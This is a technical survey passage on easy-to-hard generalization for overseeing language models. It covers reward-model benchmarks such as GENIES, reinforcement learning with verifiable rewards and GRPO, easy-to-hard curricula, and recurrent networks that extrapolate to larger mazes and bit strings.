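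Ideally, the test data differ from the training data in only one respect. If a laboratory trains a reward model on short solutions to school exercises and tests it on long solutions to college problems, a drop in accuracy could come from the harder problems or the longer solutions. Changing the responses alone can lower accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3 to 65.7 percent when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests chat-trained reward models separately on paraphrased or translated responses to the same questions and on mathematics and programming.

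A testbed also has to show whether the model could have done better. A reward model that fails on college problems may be unable to judge them, or it may be able to but have learned the wrong criterion from the exercises. The hard-label ceiling helps distinguish these cases. If a copy trained on labeled college problems succeeds, the original probably learned the wrong criterion.

### How GENIES works

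In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets and collected 15 of the most challenging into a benchmark. People can label the targets, which serve as analogies for work that people can't label.

Each example has an instruction and two responses. The reward model has to pick the response that follows the instruction better, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, a language model from early 2023, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

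Six of the pairs go from easy to hard, covering general instructions, science questions, mathematics, programming, ranking puzzles and the pattern-completion puzzles known as Raven's matrices. The researchers define difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. One of the hard ranking puzzles is to identify the second densest of seven materials from eight clues about their densities.

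Other pairs change the subject, the language or the quality of the responses. Another group, called probing pairs, tests whether a reward model has learned particular wrong lessons. In one of these pairs, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target.

For each pair, Clymer and colleagues compare three accuracies on the target set:

- S is the accuracy of the model trained on the source.
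- Z is the zero-shot accuracy from choosing whichever response the original language model finds more probable per token (roughly, per word).
- T, the "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy of the best model trained on up to 650 examples like those in the target.

They combine these into two measures:

Elicitation = S / T

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

For a reward model trained on programming problems and tested on science questions whose instructions ask for a wrong answer, S is 42.4 percent, Z is 18.4 percent and T is 95.2 percent. The high T shows that the model can learn to pick the response that follows these instructions, so the low S isn't due to a lack of ability. Elicitation is 42.4/95.2, or 45 percent, and differential elicitation is (42.4 − 18.4)/95.2, or 25 percent.

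That 25 percent is worse than tossing a coin, which would give 33 percent. It is positive only because the zero-shot choice is so bad on this target. Unlike the supervision gap recovered, differential elicitation does not divide by T − Z, so a perfect result is below 100 percent. For the 15 benchmark pairs, a perfect result averages about 48 percent.

T is an imperfect measure of ability, because training on the target can teach the model something new. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 99 percent on the hard ranking puzzles after fine-tuning, and Clymer and colleagues suspect that it learned a procedure specific to those puzzles.

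### What the reward models learned

Some results looked very good. After training on programming problems, LLaMA-30B chose the right response to 84 percent of US history questions. It scored 75 percent on hard Raven's matrices after training on much easier ones.

Results on the probing pairs were different. One type of instruction forbids something and then mentions a reward for doing it. In a simplified example, a user asks the model to name an animal that barks, tells it not to answer in capitals, and adds that it would receive $100 if it did. Reward models often gave a higher score to the response that broke the rule.

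The published breakdown gives differential elicitation for each benchmark pair, including for random guessing. Since guessing is right half the time, we can estimate the accuracies behind these figures. The estimates below assume T is 100 percent, and a lower T would move them toward 50 percent. Mass Mean Shift, described below, is an alternative to fine-tuning.

| Source | Target | Fine-tuning | Mass Mean Shift |
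|---|---|---|---|
| Easy general instructions | Hard general instructions | 83% | 81% |
| Easy programming | Hard programming | 72% | 69% |
| Raven's matrices | US history | 72% | 84% |
| Low-quality responses | High-quality responses | 21% | 34% |
| Better response is shorter | Better response is longer | Near 0% | 61% |
| General instructions and exam questions | Requests for wrong answers | 5% | 6% |
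| General instructions and exam questions | Rewards offered for disobeying | 50% | 49% |

A reward model that had learned to judge instruction-following would do well in every row. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn this by default but favored responses typical of internet text. Across all 69 pairs, accuracy correlated strongly with zero-shot accuracy (0.7) and barely with T (below 0.07). The fine-tuned model agreed with the zero-shot choice on 70 percent of target examples but was right on only 66 percent.

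The reason for this pattern is less clear. The models may have learned in training that probable responses are usually better. If so, they should have relied on probability more when it worked better on the source, but the researchers found only a weak relationship (0.2). They suggest that fine-tuning may instead pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful persona, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

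They also compared seven ways of adapting the model. Three were conventional: putting solved examples in the prompt, fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and learning a prompt. The other four used the model's activations. Mass Mean Shift, for example, takes the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, then scores new responses by how well their activations match it.

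Mass Mean Shift had the highest average differential elicitation, at 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for fine-tuning and a ceiling of about 48 percent. But about two-thirds of its advantage over fine-tuning in the breakdown comes from the pair that reverses response length, and it was close to random or worse on six of the 15 pairs. By the estimates above, those six don't include either of the benchmark's two easy-to-hard pairs. Fine-tuning was more accurate when the training and test examples came from the same set, at 94 percent compared with 86 percent for Mass Mean Shift.

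These results are from 2023 and may not apply to current reward models. As the LLaMA models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, generalization improved on pairs with large changes of subject, difficulty or format, but not on the probing pairs. A model could also do well on every task by imitating human judgments, so the results may not hold for tasks that people can't judge.

### From easily checked answers to hard-to-check ones

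An answer can be hard for a computer to check even when the problem is easy to solve. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a rule-based checker that rejected "−4in" because the reference answer was "−4ni", with the i in a different typeface. Answer format also affects how well models solve a problem. When the researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions with complicated mathematical answers, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.9 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-235B.

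In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on easily checked answers helps with hard-to-check ones. They used reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule could check, 2,000 whose answers came in more flexible formats, or 1,000 of each. The reward came from a rule-based checker, a reward model, or a hybrid of the two.

In the hybrid, the checker first accepts or rejects each attempt at a problem. The reward model then ranks the attempts within each group over a narrow range of scores, for example −0.05 to 0.05 for rejected attempts and 0.95 to 1.05 for accepted ones. Because rejected attempts can still get different scores, the generator can learn from a problem even when the checker rejects every attempt. The method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

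These are a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average scores on two sets of hard-to-check problems. It scored 47.1 percent before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Trained on easily checked answers | Trained on a mixture | Trained on hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 54.6% | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.1% | 58.9% | 54.2% |
| Hybrid | 66.3% | 64.1% | 56.5% |

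Training on easily checked answers beat training on hard-to-check answers, the kind in the test, with all three rewards. The difference was too small to mean much with the reward model alone, but much larger with the hybrid, including 73.2 against 59.0 percent on one set of 250 problems. Results were less consistent for a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. Training on easily checked answers worked better with the rule-based checker (30.3 against 27.8 percent), but training on hard-to-check answers worked better with the hybrid (34.6 against 32.6) and the reward model (30.9 against 28.7).

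The hard-to-check condition is not a true hard-label ceiling because the checker could reject correct attempts, even though the problems had correct reference answers. Part of the advantage of easily checked answers may therefore come from their more accurate rewards. The study also doesn't cover problems whose answers nobody knows, because GPT-4o compared the test answers with references.

Tao and colleagues tested the reward model separately on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems. They say most mathematics reward models are trained on easily checked answers. At its most lenient setting, this one accepted 91.7 percent of the correct responses but also 46.4 percent of the wrong ones. At its strictest, it accepted 62.4 percent of the correct responses and 18.1 percent of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4 percent of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones,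 but it could compare them with the reference answers. They did not run a matching test on easily checked answers, so we can't tell how much of the reward model's error came from the change in answer type.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied a wider shift, between problems with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. They varied the source of the prompts and the type of reward separately, while keeping the reinforcement learning algorithm the same and using 5,000 prompts in each run. These are some of the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model:

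| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Improvements transferred much better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Training on chat prompts gave 93 percent of the MATH500 improvement that came from training on mathematics with an answer check. Training on mathematics gave 71 percent of the chat-trained model's improvement on Arena-Hard and 45 percent of its improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

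Mathematics labels may still be needed. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model, trained on a large set of human preferences, may already capture some aspects of correctness. On AIME's harder competition problems, the model trained on mathematics with an answer check scored 14.3 percent, and the model trained on chat scored 11.7 percent.

A language model judge assigned the conversation scores. A second judge gave much lower scores, but the chat-trained model still led on AlpacaEval 2, with 21.9 percent against 8.9 percent for the model trained on mathematics with an answer check.

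Unlike GENIES, this experiment measures how well the generator transfers. One run used mathematics prompts and the other used chat prompts. Both used the same reward model, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores were 27 points apart. So a reward model that can evaluate conversation isn't enough if the generator is trained only on mathematics.

### Which shift predicts failure

Under a shift of either difficulty or domain, a feature that went with good responses in the source may not do so in the target. But a laboratory has more ways to deal with a change of domain, such as labeling some of the new subject's easier problems. On most of the source-target pairs that Clymer and colleagues tested, replacing just six of the 650 training examples with target examples completely changed how the model generalized. A laboratory can't supply even six such examples if the target is too hard for anyone to label.

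Harder problems are also more likely to be beyond the model's ability. GENIES provides little evidence about this because T was close to 100 percent on most pairs. Its hard sets were hard for many people, but a model with the right training could usually judge them correctly.

The fairest comparison within GENIES tests two fine-tuning sources on the same target, the hard Raven's matrices. Fine-tuning on easy matrices gave 75 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning on general instructions and exam questions gave about 61 percent, estimated the same way as before. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also found that changing domain hurt performance. On non-reasoning tasks, its trained reward models did worse than a language model acting as a judge, which scored 78.0 percent.

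*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tested critics, evaluators that estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. On data like the training data, a critic that wrote out its reasoning was modestly more accurate than one that output only a score. On harder AIME problems, the reasoning critic's mean squared error was less than half that of the score-only critic. This suggests that score-only critics are especially vulnerable to a shift in difficulty.

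On this evidence, a change of domain predicts failure somewhat better than a moderate increase in difficulty, but the direct comparison rests on one target and an estimated accuracy. Whether the more probable-sounding response is the wrong choice predicts failure better than either. It was the wrong choice for many of the requests for wrong answers, on which fine-tuned models did far worse than chance even though the underlying questions were grade-school science.

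Hard problems can have this feature too, since some are hard because they have an attractive wrong answer. GENIES includes questions modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is incorrect. On one set, a reward model trained on Raven's matrices chose the right response only 13.2 percent of the time, although T was 100 percent. A laboratory can check for this weakness by collecting the hardest problems it can still label, selecting those where the original language model assigns the wrong response a higher probability than the right one, and reporting the reward model's accuracy on them separately.

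## Reinforcement learning and curricula from easier to harder problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check instead of a reward model, so the generator can't exploit a reward model's mistakes. The laboratory has answer keys for its school exercises, so it could train the model on those and hope that the model's answers to research questions improve too. But RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, so a problem contributes to training only if the model sometimes solves it.

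### How GRPO learns from repeated attempts

Most recent experiments with RLVR use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their paper on the DeepSeekMath model. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the group:

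Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

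If the model's pass rate on a problem is p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

| Pass rate | Groups with both right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a pass rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups are wasted. Larger groups take more compute, but they help. With 64 attempts, 47 percent of groups would contain a success. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards and samples more problems until it has a full batch. This avoids empty updates, but it can't produce a signal from a problem that the model never solves.

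### Training only on easier problems

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested training on only easy problems with DELTA, a set of programming problems with adjustable difficulty. In one task, the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as those with rotating containers or gravity. Harder tiers have, for example, faster objects or polygons with more sides.

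Before training, the model rarely solved the harder problems. Afterward, it solved 70 to 85 percent of new basic problems, depending on the kind, and 50 to 75 percent at the next tier up. It solved 15 to 50 percent at the tier after that, and less than 10 percent at the hardest tier tested. This resembles the fine-tuning results, in which the benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the hardest tier, so we don't know how much better the model would have done with labels for hard problems.

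In *OMEGA*, Yiyou Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in mathematics. They generated problems from 40 templates, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on levels 1 and 2, and tested it on harder levels. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30 percent and rose by 61 percentage points at the training levels and 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

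Gains were smaller for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where higher levels have larger answers. Accuracy rose from 6 to 10 percent at level 3 and stayed at 3 percent at level 5. Training on levels 1 to 4 also left level 5 at 3 percent. If we treat the run on levels 1 to 4 as a rough ceiling for training on hard labels, easy labels matched it at level 5, but only because neither run improved accuracy there.

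These are all larger instances of a familiar kind of problem. Both studies also tested problems that require a different method, and the trained models almost always failed them. In OMEGA's training problems, for example, a model can find the roots of a polynomial by testing a list of possible fractions. One of the test problems is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational roots and requires a clever substitution. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the familiar method, on variants where it happened to work. In another, which involved the rank of a matrix, the model scored 70 percent before training and 30 points lower afterward.

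Results differ on problems that combine two skills the model practiced separately. OMEGA found little or no improvement on most of them. In DELTA, the model went from almost never succeeding to succeeding 60 to 70 percent of the time on combinations such as a moving container with gravity. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a programmer can combine two simulations by joining their code, while a mathematical combination may need a new line of reasoning. Training only on easy problems should therefore help more with a long calculation made of familiar parts than with a question that needs a new idea.

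### A comparison with training on the hardest problems

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, provide the comparison that DELTA lacks. They divided three tasks into five tiers of difficulty and left the top tier out of their main training runs. Blocksworld is a planning task about restacking blocks, Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the third task is MATH, with level 5 as the top tier. They also trained some models on the top tier alone. These are the accuracies on top-tier problems:

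| Model and task | Before training | Trained on top tier | Trained on four lower tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Blocksworld | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 8.2% | 3.7% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Blocksworld | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 13.6% | 7.6% | 10.2% |

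Training on easier problems gave better results in all six cases, even though the test problems came from the top tier. This is some of the best evidence for easy-only supervision in reinforcement learning. On Blocksworld and Countdown, this is probably because these small models almost never solved top-tier problems before training, so GRPO could learn very little from the labels. Fine-tuning might give a different result, because it can use worked solutions to problems the model never solves by itself. The reason is less clear on MATH, where the models already solved 8 and 14 percent of the top-tier problems. That should have given GRPO something to learn from, yet training on the top tier alone made both models worse.

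The difficulty gap was also small. The four lower tiers of MATH go up to level 4, one level below the test problems, whereas a laboratory may have no reliable labels for problems close in difficulty to its research questions. On MATH, the Llama model performed worse after training on the lower tiers than before.

Zeng and colleagues found another limit when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to sort lists and multiply numbers, then tested it on difficulty levels 0 to 19. When the training problems came only from levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered them. All the attempts in each group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped, and more problems of the same difficulty wouldn't have helped.

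Training on a greater variety of problems might help models generalize. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built over 100 generators of reasoning problems and used them to study transfer between subjects. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy from 23.8 to 52.9 percent in algebra and from 0.8 to 23.2 percent in geometry. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, which the training also rewarded. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and found that more kinds gave better results on 50 kinds that were not in the training data. However, their problems became harder during training, so the experiment didn't test training on easy problems alone.

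### Does RLVR extend ability or only sharpen it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RLVR beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models did as well or better when k was large. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

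Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10 to 90 percent and lowers it on another from 2 percent to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent. Given 100 attempts at each problem, however, the trained model could solve only the first, while the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have an 87 percent chance of solving the second.

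By contrast, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training, which they call ProRL, let a model solve puzzles on which its base model did poorly. DELTA includes a more controlled test based on the game Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by their colored tapes. The researchers invented a text language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions in that language. On one family of puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000.

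Ordinary GRPO made no progress on these puzzles because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Training with partial credit alone stalled with almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough for the usual all-or-nothing reward to work. After the switch to that reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also failed, and the model never produced a complete solution.

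This is good evidence that RLVR can do more than sharpen, at least in practice. The claim is hard to settle in principle because even a model with random weights would solve nearly everything given enough attempts, as Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cog-DRIFT*. They argue that what matters is whether a model can find the answer within a realistic number of attempts. But the Manufactoria result is weak evidence about easy-only supervision, since the model trained on rewarded puzzles from the same family as the test.

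If RLVR only sharpens a model, making it more likely to give right answers it could already find, then it is a form of elicitation, which could still be valuable for oversight. A high pass@100 is of little use when nobody can tell which of the 100 answers to a research question is right. A model that gives the right answer on most attempts is much more useful. Sharpening would be inadequate only for questions that the model almost never gets right.

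### Ordering problems from easy to hard

A curriculum ends with labeled hard problems, while easy-only supervision includes none. A successful curriculum therefore shows that easy problems prepare a model to learn from labeled hard problems, but it doesn't show that the model could have learned to solve hard problems without those labels.

Bengio and colleagues hoped that ordering examples from easy to hard would speed up training and lead to better solutions, but the benefits were limited in ordinary supervised learning. In 2021, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders in image classification. Order made little difference under standard conditions, but going from easy to hard helped when training time was short or labels were noisy.

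A curriculum is more likely to help in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model can learn from the label on a hard example even if it would never have produced that answer, but in GRPO, a hard problem gives no signal until the model has improved enough to solve it sometimes.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested this by training a model to spell words backward. The model began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70 percent. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths at once and ended up more accurate, even on the longest words. The comparison is clean but covers only one very simple task.

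Parashar and colleagues tried several schedules on their four lower tiers. One of them uses a bell curve whose center moves from the easiest tier to the hardest. With the tiers numbered 0 to 3, the weight on tier k after a fraction f of training is:

Weight = exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), where x = 3f^β

The setting σ controls how widely training spreads over neighboring tiers, and β controls how quickly it moves on from the easy ones. When both are 0.5, about 77 percent of the problems halfway through training come from tier 2, 17 percent from tier 3 and 6 percent from tier 1.

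For the Qwen model, this schedule reached 19.2 percent on the top tier of Countdown, compared with 9.2 percent for an even mixture of tiers and 12.6 percent for moving through the tiers strictly in order. But two other settings of the schedule scored only 7.3 and 10.2 percent. The setting that did worst on Countdown did best on Blocksworld, and the paper's main comparison uses the best of the three settings for each task. A laboratory with no labels for its hardest problems couldn't choose the setting that way. On MATH, all the schedules scored between 25.6 and 28.6 percent, so the choice hardly mattered.

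Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer training samples than training directly on the hard task. The proof depends on how many more samples direct training needs than the curriculum's final stage. In their example, the two easier stages together need 77 percent as many samples as the final stage, so the full curriculum needs 1.77 times as many as that stage alone. They assume that direct training would need 1.8 times as many, which is slightly more.

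RLVE replaces the fixed schedule with one that responds to the model's performance. For each kind of problem, it raises the difficulty one level when the model gets 90 percent of its attempts right at the current highest level, and it eventually drops the easiest levels. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across 256 kinds of problem, so no single setting would have suited them all. Adaptive training beat training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models tested.

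Zeng and colleagues then applied the method to a model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised the score by 0.49 points and used over three times the compute. The two runs used different problems as well as a different order, so adaptive difficulty may account for only part of the gain.

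A curriculum also needs the right kind of easy problem. DELTA first trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master the target puzzles, which involve patterns, after training on a family about recognizing color patterns. It made little progress on them after training on the other family, which involved treating colors as binary digits and comparing numbers.

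### Easier versions of unsolved problems

Chen and colleagues' Cog-DRIFT uses a different kind of curriculum, which keeps the hard problems but makes them easier to answer by changing their format. The problems were mathematics questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A language model rewrote each one in three formats, in order of difficulty: a question with four options, a question with ten, and a question with part of the answer filled in, such as "1__" for 101. When the Qwen3 model got at least half of its attempts at a problem right in one format, that problem moved to the next, ending with the original question.

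According to the paper, this made up to 18.9 percent of the unsolved training problems solvable, compared with 1 to 4 percent for earlier methods. The 18.9 percent appears to come from a preliminary test of fine-tuning on partly filled-in answers. In the main experiments, similar fine-tuning reached only 4.3 percent for Qwen, while the full reinforcement learning method reached 10.1 percent for Qwen and 8.6 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

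The models may already have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 percent has a 53 percent chance of remaining unsolved after 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on the original questions also brought Qwen to 6.4 percent, although it did not improve Llama. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's gain may come from a few lucky successes or from a known tendency of Qwen models to improve even when the rewards are uninformative.

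The models had also seen the answers to these problems during training, either among the options or partly filled in, so results on other problems are better evidence of learning. On six benchmarks, including the unsolved problems, Cog-DRIFT averaged 40.9 percent for Qwen, compared with 36.2 percent for the next best method. With 128 attempts per question, it beat the original model by 3.3 points, or one question out of 30, on each of two AIME competitions. The order of training also seems to have mattered, since performance on a set of hard olympiad problems reached a plateau when all the formats were mixed in equal shares but kept improving with the curriculum.

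None of this would help with a question whose answer nobody knows, because someone has to put the right answer among the options. The study also shows how unreliable labels on hard problems can be. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen failed to solve, GPT-5.4 judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. The researchers kept only the 958 problems on which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the key. This check relied on a much stronger model, which a laboratory training the strongest model won't have.

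### When the hardest examples work best

Pikus and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of GSM8K's problems made the best training data. This seems to contradict the case for starting with easy problems, but the model being trained could still solve some of the hard ones. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the hardest tenth, 34.1 percent of training steps produced a mixture of right and wrong attempts, compared with 3.7 percent on the easiest tenth.

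The advantage nearly disappeared with a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B gained 40.3 points from the hardest problems and 36.5 from the easiest, because it still failed enough of the easy ones to learn from them. By contrast, Parashar and colleagues' Qwen model scored zero on every tier of Blocksworld after training on only the second-hardest tier. When its training also included the easier tiers, it solved over 20 percent of the second-hardest problems. All of these results fit the table of pass rates. The best training problems are ones the model sometimes solves, and whether they come from the easy or hard end of a dataset depends on the model.

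The gains on GSM8K are suspiciously large. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by 39 points, so it must have started at 61 percent or lower. Yet Stojanovski and colleagues measured 76 percent for an older Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters, using eight worked examples in the prompt. Some of the larger model's answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. If so, the "hardest" tenth would include simple problems that it had answered in the wrong format, and training on them would raise its score substantially without teaching it much new mathematics.

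Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard examples generalizes better to much harder problems. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each of 15 AIME questions. It solved five before training, five after training on the easiest problems and six after training on the hardest. A difference of one question is too small to support the claim.

### Hard problems that are easy to check

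Some hard problems need no human label, because a program can check the answer even if nobody has worked it out. For example, a program can easily check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules. RLVE includes a calculus task in which the program picks a function, differentiates it and has the model recover the original function from the derivative. The program never has to solve an integral, so it can generate arbitrarily hard problems and still reward correct answers.

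He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write such programs and kept 418 of them. Because these programs can run a search or check a proposed answer, they can reward solutions to problems that the language model couldn't solve by reasoning in words. Training on these tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 9.8 to 14.0 percent on the 2024 AIME problems, even though the training data included no competition mathematics.

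For problems like these, a laboratory doesn't need easy-to-hard generalization, since it can reward right answers at any difficulty. But no program can check most explanations of an experimental result. The laboratory could train a model on hard problems that a program can check and hope the model also improves on hard problems that a program can't check. It would then be relying on transfer between kinds of problems instead of levels of difficulty, and that transfer was only partial in the experiments on mathematics and conversation.

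## Recurrent networks and added computation on larger problem instances

Some hard problems, such as sums with more digits, are just longer versions of easy ones. Training on labeled easy problems should be enough for these if a model learns the procedure and can keep applying it for as long as the problem requires. An ordinary neural network can't do this in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and uses each one once. A recurrent network reuses the same layers, so researchers can run it for longer on a bigger problem without retraining it.

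### A running sum by hand

The simplest test task is the prefix sum. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s up to that position, and 0 otherwise. For the input 101101, the output is 110110.

Suppose a block of layers has learned one rule. The first position copies its input bit. Each other position copies its left neighbor's output bit once there is one, flipping it if its own input bit is 1. On the input 101101, the first application of the rule gives 1. The second keeps the 1 because the second input bit is 0, and the third flips it to 0 because the third input bit is 1. Each application adds one bit to the answer, so the full answer, 110110, takes six applications. An eight-bit string needs two more applications of the same rule. A network with six separate layers could solve six-bit strings this way, but it would have no layer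 left for a seventh bit.

### Strings, mazes and chess puzzles

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on small problems and tested them on larger or harder ones. The block that the network repeats has four layers, so it can pass information four positions along a string in each repetition. The intermediate outputs showed that the network settled the early bits before the later ones, much like the rule above.

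| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Same repetitions as in training | More repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits | 25 to 35% (40 bits) | Over 90% |
| Mazes | 9 by 9 | 13 by 13 | About 50% | Over 70% |
| Chess puzzles | Rated below 1,385 | Rated above 1,385 | Not given as a number | Modest improvement |

Ordinary networks of the same depth got 22 to 25 percent of the 40-bit strings right. Much deeper networks, with 132 to 528 layers, reached at most 53 percent. They had more than enough layers for information to cross the string, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. Reusing the same weights seems to push the network toward learning a rule that works at every step.

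The researchers also trained networks directly on the larger problems. These networks solved more than 99 percent of the prefix sums and 97 percent of the mazes, which sets the hard-label ceiling. An untrained network would solve almost none of either, so the supervision gap recovered on mazes is about 70/97, or 72 percent.

Chess is the most interesting case for oversight because the board size is fixed and a harder puzzle isn't simply a longer one. Extra repetitions also helped least in chess. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that the puzzle ratings, which come from human players, may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

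### Overthinking and two remedies

More repetitions can also ruin a correct answer. In one of the 2021 mazes, the network found the right path, kept it for two repetitions, and then changed a few pixels. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this decay "overthinking" and propose two remedies.

The first, recall, gives the block the original problem at every repetition. Without it, the network sees the problem only once and then works from its internal state, so a distortion in that state carries forward. To test this, the researchers let a network work on one maze and then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. With recall, the network recovered and solved the original maze.

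The second remedy is a progressive loss, which changes the training:

1. Run the network for a random number of repetitions and keep the resulting state.
2. Treat that state as a new starting point and run the network for another random number of repetitions.
3. Adjust the weights to bring the final output closer to the right answer, counting only the second run.

Training therefore teaches the network to improve partial solutions, including ones that contain errors. The network also can't learn a procedure that only works on, say, the fifth repetition, because it has no count of the repetitions already run.

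With both remedies, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97 percent of 512-bit strings after about 200 repetitions, though training used at most 30. Networks with neither remedy solved none. Networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved 97 percent of 59-by-59 mazes with both remedies and 83 percent with recall alone. Those with both remedies also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. In chess, the remedies improved results by only 4 percent.

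Bansal and colleagues got a less reassuring result in a preliminary experiment in the same paper, which used a different loss that penalized long running times. The resulting maze network scored over 99 percent on its training data and 93.8 percent on 33-by-33 mazes, but it solved no 59-by-59 mazes. A developer who tested it only up to 33 by 33 would have had little warning of this failure.

### What the maze network learned

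Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested Bansal's maze network and varied more than the mazes' size. On mazes like those in training, it did even better than before, solving all 100 test mazes at every size tested, up to 99 by 99, after 3,000 repetitions.

But every training maze had started in a dead end, a square with only one way out. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting squares with several exits, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes, the training size, fell from 100 to 72 percent. Mazes with loops also lowered accuracy sharply. On these, the network's output had stopped changing after 30 repetitions even when it was wrong, so running it longer didn't help.

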